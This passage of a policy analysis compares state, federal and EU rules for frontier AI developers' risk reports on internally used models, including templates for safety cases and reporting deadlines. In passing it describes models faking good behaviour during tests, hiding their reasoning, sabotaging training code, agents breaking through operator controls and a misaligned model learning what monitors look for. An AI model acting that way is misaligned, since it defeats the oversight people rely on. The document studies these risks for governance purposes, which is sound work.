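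New York's choice looks better for these summaries. With most quarterly summaries, the recipient will need to notice omissions and ask for more information rather than respond to an emergency, and DFS has the rulemaking power to insist. If a summary does contain something urgent, DFS can pass it to emergency officials, and the separate 24-hour rule still covers incidents that pose an imminent danger. But New York lacks independent evidence. Its act has no audit and, as Davis Wright Tremaine notes, no whistleblower provisions, whereas safety staff in Illinois can take a warning directly to the agency that holds their employer's summaries. A state writing a new law could send the summaries to an office like New York's and also adopt Illinois's checks.

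### One document, three copies

From January 2027, a large frontier developer may have to report the same assessment to three states. Critics of state AI laws consider this wasteful. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned of a "patchwork that could disrupt innovation", according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026).

The complaint about workload is weak for these summaries, because the three duties are so alike that a developer can write one document and send it to all three states. The similarity is deliberate, and the largest companies asked for it. Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI told Illinois senators in April that aligned laws in the three states could create a de facto national direction, although the company thought the federal government was better placed to lead on frontier safety.

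The alignment may not last. Kudon complained that Illinois's audit had already broken an understanding that the three states would follow one framework in the first year. New York could diverge next if DFS prescribes a detailed form. Even then, a developer could write its summary to New York's standard and send it to all three states, giving California and Illinois a better document than their own laws require.

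Filing in three states also raises the maximum penalty for lying. If a developer sent the same false summary to all three states in each of four quarters, and courts treated each filing as a separate violation, the maximum would be $4 million in California and $10 million each in New York and Illinois, or $24 million in total. That is almost 5% of annual revenue for a developer just above the $500 million threshold, but trivial for the largest developers.

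The security objection is stronger, because identical wording does not reduce the number of copies. If each agency had an independent 2% chance of a leak in a given year, the chance of at least one leak among the three would be about 5.9%. A thief needs to break into only the weakest of the three systems, and New York's power to share the summaries could create more copies. The states could reduce this risk by keeping the summaries in one secure system open to officials from all three, but none of the acts provides for one.

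In principle, three readers are also more likely than one to spot a problem, but only if they can talk to one another. DFS could send a summary to officials in California or Illinois, but those officials have no express power to send one back.

### Whether Congress will override the states

A federal law could end the duplication by preempting, or displacing, the state laws. Congress has not passed one as of early December 2026. The Senate rejected a broad proposal 99–1 in 2025. That December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband funding from states with AI laws it considered onerous. By June 2026 that effort had stalled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

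The White House also pressed Congress to act. It released a blueprint on 20 March under which states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development", according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026). Hochul signed New York's final text a week later.

The most developed attempt began on 4 June, when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft. It would have frozen state laws on how companies build AI models for three years and put the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation in charge of federal oversight. Independent auditors would have audited large developers every six months. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

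Its sponsors then split the draft into separate bills. Obernolte introduced the one on catastrophic risk, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July, with Trahan among the cosponsors. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists audits, incident reporting and ongoing risk assessments among the Act's requirements. In September, Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that Trahan's office said the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". Obernolte then hoped for a committee hearing in November and a floor vote in December.

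Full preemption has since become less likely. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act to displace only state laws less stringent than the federal one, and might proceed without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. If that version required no periodic report on internal use, the state duties to submit summaries would presumably survive as the stricter rule. If it required a yearly report, lawyers could argue over whether a short quarterly summary to a state was more or less stringent than a detailed annual report to the federal government.

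Illinois also created a way for federal rules to displace its summaries without preemption. In New York, a developer that follows a designated federal standard is excused only from the state's rules on incident reports. Illinois's May draft was similarly narrow, but the enacted text treats such a developer as complying with the whole act, to the extent that it meets the federal standard. The standard must include incident reporting and outside audits and must address catastrophic risk in ways "substantially equivalent" to the Illinois act, but the act does not expressly require it to include internal-use summaries. A developer could therefore claim that following the standard ended its quarterly duty. The agency could best guard against that claim by refusing to designate any federal standard that lacked an equivalent report.

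## What a useful report contains and how often it should come

The laws of California, New York and Illinois require summaries of the catastrophic risk from developers' internal use of their own models, but don't prescribe what the summaries should contain. Two groups of researchers proposed contents in 2026. Delaney and colleagues wrote a template for a full safety case. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) contains questions for developers to answer about the models they use in-house. Both groups wrote with the state submissions in mind and recommended a report at least once a quarter, with an extra one when something important changes.

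### Means, motive and opportunity

Delaney and colleagues want developers to answer three questions about both misbehaving models and malicious insiders. Could the model or person cause serious harm and hide it (means)? Are they inclined to do so (motive)? Would the company's controls let them do it undetected (opportunity)? The table shows the main evidence the template calls for.

| | A model acting on its own | A malicious insider |
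|---|---|---|
| Means | Scores on hard coding and AI-research tests; the share of the company's real programming tasks that the model can do; its ability to hide its reasoning or recognise a test | How much the internal model adds to what public models already offer someone planning a weapon or cyberattack; whether it refuses harmful requests from staff |
| Motive | Tests that give the model an apparently unwatched chance to misbehave; cheating on tasks; odd behaviour in everyday use, even if harmless | Background checks; breaches of security rules, malicious or not; the number of people flagged as a concern |
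| Opportunity | What the model can run or change; how much of its code goes into use without human review; how often monitors catch known bad behaviour, and how often they raise false alarms | The number of people at each level of access, including access to versions without safety filters; logging; actions that need more than one person's approval |

Delaney and colleagues advise developers not to rely on the absence of a single factor, even though harm requires means, motive and opportunity, because the argument for each factor's absence weakens at a different rate. The argument that a model lacks the means to do harm is the most likely to fail over time, as models improve. The argument that it lacks the opportunity is strongest when the company regularly attacks its own controls. Delaney and colleagues expect motive to matter most in the long run, when models will have the ability and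 access to do harm. But motive is hard to measure, because models sometimes fake good behaviour during tests.

Even a short summary should name the main evidence behind each rating, because an argument that a model lacks the means to cause harm can weaken. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) of February rated the risk from automated research as very low because its best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.6, was far from able to automate research fully. But the model had already reached the ceiling of most of the relevant tests, so the rating rested mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic staff, according to *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A state official who read only "very low" would not have known this. By August the company had less confidence in its assessment, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to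 release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

### Rules for an honest report

Delaney and colleagues also say that a developer should give the strongest counterarguments to its own conclusions. They consider false precision worse than admitted doubt, so they want the developer to state its uncertainty, with bounds where possible. If the developer leaves out a kind of evidence that the template lists, it should explain why that evidence would be uninformative, so that readers can tell a deliberate omission from a gap in the assessment. Delaney and colleagues cite METR's evaluation of GPT-5, in which METR stated that the model's limited abilities made certain sabotage tests unnecessary.

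A rule requiring developers to list the tests they skipped and give their reasons would be the most valuable addition to the state summaries. California lets a developer leave a finding out of its confidential summary without noting the omission. With such a list, even a reader without technical training would have a specific question to ask.

The template puts the material on insiders in a separate confidential annex. An employee who knew how the company vets staff and what its monitors look for could use that knowledge to avoid detection, and companies rarely publish the results of security tests for the same reason. Even if the whole state submission is confidential, a separate annex would let an agency show an outside expert the material on the model's behaviour without also revealing the company's internal security measures. Delaney and colleagues add that developers should consider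 whether a misbehaving AI system could get hold of what they disclose.

They do not expect a full safety case every quarter. The depth of a report should match the increase in capability or risk since the last one, and a developer can cite recent expensive tests instead of repeating them. If little has changed, a quarterly report can mostly reaffirm the existing case and update figures such as the number of people with access.

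### What each disclosure gives away

Charnock and colleagues sort their questions into four categories and weigh the benefit of each kind of answer against the danger of disclosing it.

| Category | Example questions | Benefit | Danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How does the model score on tests of AI research? How much of the company's internal computing goes to it? | Outsiders can spot sudden jumps and follow the pace of progress | Competitors learn the company's research strategy and may speed up in response |
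| Usage | Which tasks does the model do? How long does it work without human steering? | Outsiders can estimate how far an accident might spread | Competitors learn about private workflows, and the company may attract criticism |
| Safety mitigations | Which monitors and controls are in place? How has the company tried to defeat them? | Experts can judge the protections and find holes | Attackers or a misaligned model could learn what to evade |
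| Governance | Which uses are forbidden? Who has access? | Outsiders can judge whether the company manages its models responsibly | The company may avoid examining itself closely, for fear of having to disclose the result |

Charnock and colleagues generally propose giving the public a broad summary and sending the details to regulators or trusted evaluators. This deals with most of the dangers from competitors and attackers. They acknowledge that a regulator could still find a company's practices inadequate, but that is a reason to have the reports.

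The danger in the last row is more serious for the state summaries because the laws require a summary of "any assessment", so a developer that assesses less has less to report. A fixed list of questions would reduce the incentive to assess less, because the developer would have to answer them whether or not it had done an assessment that quarter.

Charnock and colleagues recognise that companies may resist answering everything, so they would start with four questions that they think cost companies little:

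1. Which worrying behaviours does the company monitor its models for, and how will it respond if it sees them?
2. Broadly, how do the abilities of its internal models differ from those of its public ones?
3. What protections apply to the internal models?
4. What proportion of changes to the systems that train its frontier models does a human expert review, and how?

The fourth question is the best of these for a recurring report because the answer is a number that the company can calculate from its records and an official can compare with last quarter's. A fall from 80% to 30% would justify a call to the company, even from an office with no AI specialists. The company could inflate the figure by counting a quick glance as a review, so the question also covers the method.

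The question about abilities is easier to answer misleadingly, because a developer can choose which true result to report. Anthropic's August report disclosed an unreleased model called Model 2. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a general capability index put Model 2 only about a month of progress ahead of its predecessors, but it scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model could stand in for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. An agency should therefore ask for the same measures every time.

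### Which models, and compared with what

The two proposals disagree about which models belong in a report. Delaney and colleagues include a system if it poses a higher risk than any the developer has released. It might be riskier because it is more capable, has fewer safety features, or went through unusual training that makes misalignment harder to rule out. This test has no computing threshold, so it would cover capable models trained with too little computing power to meet California's definition. Charnock and colleagues include any model that does "privileged tasks", such as writing training data, evaluating other models or maintaining the company's core systems, even if customers can use the same model.

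Claude Opus 4.6 shows the difference. Anthropic had released it, but staff also used it heavily for coding and generating data, and the February report focused on it in assessing sabotage risk. Charnock and colleagues would include it. Delaney and colleagues' scope test would require nothing beyond the legal minimum unless internal use made the model riskier than the version on sale. The broader definition is better for sabotage, because a model with access to the company's training code can do damage there whether or not the public can buy it.

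They also differ over comparisons with other AI systems and companies. Delaney and colleagues would accept a safety case showing that an internal model adds no meaningful risk beyond that of publicly available AI systems and other tools. Charnock and colleagues worry that a company could defend its weak internal governance by pointing to competitors whose governance is weaker. Even if no company argues this way, the public baseline will rise as companies release more dangerous models, so a model that adds little risk beyond it could still be very dangerous.

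Anthropic's February report assessed both the risk its models added to the risk from other developers and the risk if every developer had similar models and practices. An emergency agency mainly needs to know the total risk, because a hospital has to prepare for an attack regardless of which company's model helped the attacker.

### What one company already publishes

Anthropic's Risk Reports are a useful comparison because they are voluntary, public and far longer than a summary. Anthropic planned to publish one every three to six months. The February report assessed the company's activities as a whole, including models that only staff could use, and rated four dangers: sabotage by AI models, automated research, known chemical and biological weapons, and novel ones. For each, it described the threat, the models' abilities, the protections in place and the remaining risk. The August report,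 Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), also has sections on the review a model goes through before internal use, the limitations of the company's monitoring, and Claude's review of the misalignment assessment.

The August report weakens the claim that governments can learn about unreleased models only confidentially. Anthropic publicly disclosed that its staff used Model 2 heavily for coding and data generation and that it had no plans to release the model, as Axios reported. It also raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". But Anthropic chose to publish this information, and a less forthcoming company could have withheld it.

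The public versions omit some material. One entry in the February report's table of contents reads only "[Appendix redacted]". In a related report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic said it removed text that would make misuse more likely, or that would reveal commercially sensitive information without enough public benefit to justify it. Technical staff can read the full text, and Anthropic asks internal and external reviewers whether the redactions are appropriate. For its review of a similar report on Opus 4.6, METR received a version that included redacted passages (METR, 2026).

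A short statement can let readers who cannot see the full text know whether the missing parts matter. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assesses risks from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, opens with a statement that, except where noted, METR left out no information from any of the companies that was important to its conclusions. States could require a similar sentence in every summary, which would burden developers very little.

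A public report of this kind would not satisfy the state laws by itself. Anthropic wrote in February that it had not designed the report to cover every regulatory requirement and would meet any others through separate documents. The most obvious gap is cyberattacks, which are one of the routes to catastrophe in the state definitions. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), they have no chapter or rating of their own in the August report, an exclusion Mowshowitz found odd.

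Other developers' reports have gaps too. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* praises Meta for combining its evidence into an overall assessment of loss of control, but criticises it for ignoring the possibility that misalignment spreads while a model is in use. Anthropic analysed that possibility for Mythos Preview, but the later sections of its report, on overall risk, never referred to the analysis. An agency with a standard list of dangers could at least see which ones a company had skipped.

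Even a detailed and honest report can be wrong. In the August report, Anthropic disclosed that filters meant to stop its models from helping with biological weapons had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors. They were off from May 2025 to April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The February report had listed such filters among the company's protections, and nobody had noticed the gap. Under either template, the company could not have reported a failure it didn't know about. But the kind of evidence Delaney and colleagues want under "opportunity" might have revealed it, if the company had tested the filters on every route into its models, including the contractors'.

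Outside reviewers can catch weak reasoning, but so far they have worked slowly and with limited access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), METR's review of the August report, was published on 20 October, 67 days after the report. At that speed, a review of a quarterly report would arrive only about three weeks before the next one. The reviewers relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, although it made no redactions. Later agreements give some evaluators much more access.

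Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders may be unable to verify what a developer writes, but they think developers have only weak incentives to mislead because published frameworks and reports leave a record that regulators can use later. That is too optimistic for a confidential summary that few people will read and that can be too vague to disprove. Their table offers a better safeguard, since many of its questions require dates, numbers or specific practices that an investigator could check.

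### When a report falls due

Delaney and colleagues give developers a decision rule with three questions:

1. **Is the system in scope?** If it is no riskier than anything the developer has released, the developer owes nothing beyond its existing legal duties. Minor changes, such as adding a single tool, do not bring a system into scope.
2. **Has something invalidated the previous safety case?** If any of the three factors has worsened, or an unforeseen serious incident has occurred, the developer sends an update within 14 days. The update covers everything if the old case has largely failed, and only the changed factors if part of it still holds. A developer with no safety case has to write one.
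3. **Have three months passed since the last report?** If so, the developer sends a routine report. This catches small changes that add up to a large one.

Suppose a developer files its quarterly summary on 1 April and starts using a riskier model on 10 April. Under a quarterly rule, the agency learns of the model on 1 July, 82 days later. If the model invalidates the old safety case as soon as staff start using it, the 14-day rule requires the developer to tell the agency by 24 April, 68 days sooner. The agency still learns after the model is in use, because the rule does not require the developer to wait for approval.

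A quarterly rule can also miss a model's entire period of internal use. Mythos Preview spent 42 days in-house before Anthropic announced it, and a quarter has about 91 days. If a 42-day period starts on a random day, it includes a filing date only if it starts in the 42 days up to that date. The chance is 42/91, or about 46%. More than half of such models would reach the public before they appeared in a summary. The same calculation for other periods and intervals gives these results:

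| Time in internal use before release | Monthly filing | Quarterly filing | Yearly filing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 days | 70% | 23% | 6% |
| 42 days | 100% | 46% | 12% |
| 182 days | 100% | 100% | 50% |

Mythos Preview would have been one of the luckier cases. If summaries were due on the first day of each calendar quarter, the agency would have received one on 1 April, 36 days after internal use began and six days before the announcement. Under the 14-day rule, it would have heard about the model by 10 March.

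These figures assume that each summary is current on its filing date. Anthropic published its August report on the 14th, but the report covered events only up to 15 July. If state summaries had the same 30-day lag, a model that spent 42 days in-house would appear in one before release only if internal use started between 42 and 30 days before a filing date. That 12-day window lowers the chance from 46% to 12/91, or about 13%. A model that staff first used on 10 June would miss the 1 July summary and first appear on 1 October, 113 days after that first use. An agency should therefore require developers to state the date up to which their summary is current and to add a short note about any important change since then.

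The weakness of the 14-day rule is that it relies on the developer to notice the change and admit that it matters. Infobae's *Anthropic advirtió a los inversores que su IA es un riesgo* (2026) reports that Anthropic, which uses Claude to help build the next Claude, warned investors in its October 2026 stock-market filing that it tracks its pace with lagging indicators and might not recognise a significant acceleration until afterwards.

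Companies can also miss their own deadlines. A post titled *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* accuses the company of breaking its policy on when to publish a discussion of a new model's risks. It cites signs that launch partners had access to Mythos Preview well before 7 April. Whether or not the accusation is right, outsiders had to infer when that access began from testimonials and passing remarks.

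A fixed date avoids this problem because anyone can see when a report is late. Charnock and colleagues consider a fixed date easier to enforce for that reason, and suggest a report every 90 days or after a significant change, whichever comes sooner. They would also require a report when a company gives a model a new kind of privileged task, even if the company thinks its safety case already covers that task. A new task is easier to check than a change in risk, because the company's records should include the date the model started it.

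The two kinds of deadline work better together than alone. The 14-day deadline may still tempt a company to rush its analysis or to decide that a change was insignificant. A state could reduce both temptations by asking for only a one-paragraph notice within 14 days of first use and the full argument later. None of the three state laws requires such a notice, but a developer could offer one voluntarily.

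### Who can use which information

A report with everything in both templates would be too technical for most emergency planners and too sensitive for several state offices to hold. Sorting the items by use avoids both problems.

| Best use | Items | What the reader can do |
|---|---|---|
| An emergency agency can act on them | The rating for each danger and any change in it; what an internal model can do that public ones cannot; a failed safeguard, with dates; theft of a model's weights | Warn hospitals, utilities or government IT staff; run an exercise; call the developer |
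| Only a technical evaluator can use them fully | Test scores; how often monitors catch misbehaviour; whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer; methods and scoring rules | Judge whether the evidence supports the rating |
| Too sensitive to copy | Who can reach the weights, and how; what the monitors look for; working methods of getting past safeguards; unpatched flaws in other people's software | Inspect them at the developer's office |

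The items for the emergency agency would fit on a page or two. In the case of Mythos Preview, Cal OES could have acted on one sentence saying that an internal model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems. Its cybersecurity centre could have told state departments to prepare for a wave of urgent software updates without knowing what the flaws were. The items should also include theft of model weights, because the developer does not have to report it separately unless someone is hurt.

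The technical items are worth collecting only if someone qualified reads them. Delaney and colleagues accept that the value of their framework depends on regulators' ability to assess what they receive. An agency without specialists can still check whether a test has disappeared since the last report or a figure has changed sharply, but it cannot judge whether a 90% detection rate is good enough for a particular model. To judge that, it would need to hire evaluators or be able to share the report with outside evaluators.

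For the most sensitive items, the agency could hold a short description and leave the documents with the developer. Delaney and colleagues, by contrast, want developers to submit the insider annex to regulators. That would give the government a copy the company can't alter later, which would matter in an investigation. But with three states collecting reports, it would also create at least three copies of a guide to a company's internal security. The developer could instead file a cryptographic fingerprint of the annex, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the document. Officials who later inspected the annex could then confirm that it was the original, and a thief who broke into the agency's system would get the code but not the annex.

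## The US federal government: a quarterly rule that was dropped and a confidential review that replaced it

Under the state laws, developers decide what goes into a summary, whereas officials would have asked the questions in the quarterly report that the federal government proposed in 2024. President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, directed the Commerce Department to make companies developing the most powerful AI models report to the government on an ongoing basis. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, sent those companies a compulsory survey in January 2024. In September it proposed a rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (Federal Register, 2024), that would have required quarterly reports.

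BIS relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president demand reports, inspect company records and take sworn testimony to find out whether American industry can support national defence. BIS argued that military suppliers would come to depend on large AI models, so the government needed to know whether the models were reliable, how well companies protected them and whether enemies could use them to develop weapons. None of the three state laws gives the receiving agency comparable inspection powers.

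### What companies would have reported

A company would have had to notify BIS if it was conducting a training run of more than 10^26 operations, or planned to within six months. California later used the same threshold. The rule would also have covered anyone with a computing cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations per second and linked at more than 300 gigabits per second. At 10^20 operations per second, a run of 10^26 operations would take a million seconds, or about 12 days.

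The reporting process had up to four steps:

1. The company notifies BIS by 15 April, 15 July, 15 October and 15 January, listing the activities it plans for the next six months.
2. BIS sends questions, and the company answers within 30 days.
3. If a notification or an answer is incomplete, the company has 14 days to resubmit it. BIS can keep sending it back until it is complete.
4. If BIS wants an answer clarified, the company has seven days to respond, though it can ask for more time.

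A company that had filed once and then had nothing to report would have had to confirm that every quarter, but could have stopped after seven confirmations in a row.

BIS's questions had to cover at least four topics: the company's training plans and the security of its training; who held the model weights and how they were protected; the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for flaws and dangerous abilities; and any other matter related to safety or national security. BIS particularly wanted to know whether a model could copy itself, find and exploit software flaws, or make biological weapons easier to develop.

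The proposal was much stronger than the state laws on follow-up. BIS would have sent back an answer that said only "risks remain low". The proposal also covered planned models, so BIS could have learned of a model months before it existed, whereas a state may not hear of one until after the developer's staff have started using it.

But the rule was weaker on internal use. It defined reportable activities as large training runs and large clusters, and didn't mention the use of a finished model. According to the introduction, companies were expected to report changes to information they had already given, but under the rule itself a company with no current or planned activity could simply confirm that it had none. A developer that discovered a dangerous ability after training could have argued that it had nothing to report, although frontier companies rarely go a quarter without planning another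 large run.

The reports would have been confidential, because the Defense Production Act prohibits the government from publishing such information unless the president determines that withholding it is contrary to the national defence. BIS called the information extremely sensitive and asked for advice on storing it, though the proposal had companies email their notifications.

### The objections

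The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), a business lobby, wanted yearly reports. BIS had estimated that between zero and 15 companies would file reports and that the work would take 5,000 hours a year in total. The Chamber divided 5,000 by 15 and objected that 333 hours per company was too low, because each report would need engineers, testers, forecasters and lawyers. It treated 333 hours as the most BIS expected of a company, but that is the average only if all 15 companies file. If five filed, the average would be 1,000 hours.

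Even if the true figure were 3,330 hours, ten times the Chamber's, that would be less than two full-time jobs. BIS expected the rule to affect only well-resourced technology companies, so the workload is a poor argument against quarterly reports. The Chamber asked for secure storage and an exemption from federal public-records requests, and did not object to confidentiality.

The objection to the threshold was more convincing. The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule* (2024) supported collecting information about the industry but called computing power a poor measure of risk, as critics of California's bill later did. Anthropic's 2026 releases have strengthened that argument. The think tank wanted thresholds based on what models can do. It also warned that open-source projects often have no clear owner who could report on the weights.

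Other critics thought BIS was asking for too little. Chaudhry (2024) wrote *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements* for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. He wanted BIS to receive the raw test data, including outliers, because an average can hide the one result that matters. He also asked for the testers' qualifications and conflicts of interest, a confidential channel for employees, and notice within a week when a model showed an unexpected dangerous ability. The one-week notice would have added event-triggered reports to those due on fixed dates, a combination both research groups recommended for the state submissions in 2026.

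President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). BIS had not finalised the rule by then, so the quarterly duty never took effect and provides no evidence about whether companies would have answered candidly or whether BIS would have used the answers. A president could probably revive the duty without new legislation, because the power to demand the reports came from the Defense Production Act.

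### Testing by agreement

Voluntary testing by a small centre in the Commerce Department survived. The Biden administration created the centre in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and later the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). OpenAI and Anthropic have had agreements with it since 2024. Google, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026, by which time the centre had completed more than 40 assessments, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

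These agreements let the government test a model itself, which a summary cannot do. But nobody has to act on the results. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the centre had only a peripheral role in June, when the administration used export controls to block two Anthropic models. The same month, the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments.

The centre is also short of money and leaders. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). A House bill would raise the centre's funding to $20 million, but its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre needs closer to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

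In April 2026 the White House removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned about three months later. In November the centre still had no permanent leader, and two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that White House officials might alter or mute findings to suit the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre influence and money.

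### The secret framework

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It directs agencies to develop classified tests of models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before its planned release to other trusted partners. An earlier draft had allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry had pushed for 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The order says this part does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval of new models.

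The administration finished the detailed framework by its deadline of 1 August but did not publish it. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the tests and thresholds are classified but the framework itself is not. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic saw a draft in July, and Fortune (2026) reports that they submitted edits. *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News) reports that the framework was still unpublished in September and that neither the government nor the companies had to disclose the results of a review or whether one had taken place.

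| | Proposed rule of 2024 | Framework of 2026 | State summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Compulsory | Voluntary | Compulsory |
| Timing | Quarterly | Before a planned release | Quarterly by default |
| What the government gets | Answers to its questions | Access to the model | A summary written by the developer |
| Dangers covered | National security risks in general | Cyber capabilities | Weapons, cyberattacks and other serious crimes, loss of control |
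| Are the rules public? | Yes | No | Yes |

The framework would have worked fairly well for Claude Mythos Preview. A review 30 days before its announcement could have begun on 8 March, 12 days after Anthropic's staff started using the model and more than three weeks before a quarterly summary due on 1 April. But Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2, so the 30-day review would never have begun. A developer may ask the government to classify a model still under development, but it doesn't have to. The state summaries therefore cover models that the federal review can miss.

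### Incident reports and pending bills

Federal officials have since turned to reports of incidents that have already happened. In October the White House's new Super Intelligence Force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and it put Emil Michael, a Pentagon official, in charge of designing a process. Around the same time, three federal agencies published voluntary guidance asking developers to report near-misses and cases in which an AI agent broke through its operator's controls without being told to, even if nobody outside the company was affected (Hoefer 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The guidance is much broader than the states' definition of a critical safety incident, most of which requires actual harm.

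The word "must" had little law behind it. No federal system generally required companies to report dangerous AI behaviour when they discovered it, CNA reported in mid-September. Several bills would change that:

- A House bill introduced on 25 June would make developers report their models' dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026).
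- The AI Incident Reporting Act would make the Commerce Department tell congressional leaders and the relevant committees when it received a report of a serious incident.
- A draft that Anthropic has shared with lawmakers would require developers to report major safety incidents to Commerce, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Outside evaluators would review each developer regularly but would have to alert Commerce only if they found an imminent risk, within 72 hours. The draft would also override some state laws.

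In the most recent step, which is voluntary, officials met on 3 December with six companies that had signed the administration's AI accord, a safety pact. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to aim to have a board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027. The milestones it lists do not include a report to the government.

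### Does confidentiality remove public scrutiny?

In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. In their letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), they warned that a lack of accountability would damage public trust in the government, and said that Congress needed to see the framework while deciding how to regulate AI. Americans for Responsible Innovation compared the review to bank regulation, in which outside auditors know what counts as a violation and customers know that their bank must meet strong standards.

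Secrecy can also favour the companies that are included. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, argues that the largest developers know the rules while their smaller competitors do not. The White House generally left smaller and open-source companies out of its preview, although Fortune (2026) reported that some smaller companies attended the meeting on 4 August.

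Transformer points out that OpenAI's and Anthropic's published accounts of their summer models list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by the American centre. The centre may have found nothing, or it may have found serious flaws and reported them privately. Because the reviews are confidential, the public cannot tell whether the centre needs better staff or is already doing good work.

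There is a strong security case for keeping the tests themselves secret. A developer that knew the exact tasks could train a model to do well or badly on them, and a foreign government could learn which abilities American officials considered most useful. Semafor argues that the review's real use is to give the government a head start on new cyber capabilities, for attack as well as defence, and that the government would want to keep this head start private anyway. Confidentiality may also make companies more candid. Hoefer notes that a frank account of what failed and when engineers knew about it would help someone suing the company as much as someone trying to prevent the next failure.

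None of this justifies hiding the whole framework. The government classified the tests and thresholds but not the framework, so it evidently did not consider every rule on timing, eligibility and appeals a military secret.

*Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) proposes that the government keep technical findings classified but publish the kinds of capability that trigger a review, the maximum length of a review and the criteria for choosing trusted partners. Each year it would also publish the number of models reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended. De Mooy's precedent is export control, where the government has for decades published thresholds, such as the length of encryption keys, while keeping its assessment methods classified. Developers could aim just below a published threshold, so officials would need the power to update it.

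The 2024 rule supports De Mooy's position. The reports would have been as closed to the public as the state summaries, but BIS published the computing threshold, the deadlines and the topics, and within a month outsiders had identified the threshold's weakness. Confidential reporting stops the public from scrutinising what a company writes, but they can still scrutinise the system if the rules are open.

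The states already publish their rules, but they lack the aggregate results that De Mooy also discusses. None of the three laws requires an agency to publish even the number of summaries it receives. Averages or anonymous findings would be hard to publish safely, because so few companies file that readers could often guess which one had raised its risk rating. Statistics about the agency's own work would reveal much less. These could include how many summaries arrived on time, how many officials read them, how often they asked for more and whether they acted on any. Legislators should make publication a legal duty, because the administration could end the federal centre's public reports without changing any law.

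## The European Union: full model reports to a technical regulator

A company that follows the European Union's Code of Practice sends a full report on each of its most advanced models to the AI Office, a specialist regulator inside the European Commission. But the report is due when the company releases the model, so the company may never report on a model it doesn't release.

The underlying duty comes from Article 55 of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), which requires companies to assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of their most capable general-purpose models, roughly the risks of large-scale harm that only such models pose. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the US state laws. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would therefore fall under the European rules but not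 California's summary requirement, and some of Anthropic's 2026 releases may be in that position.

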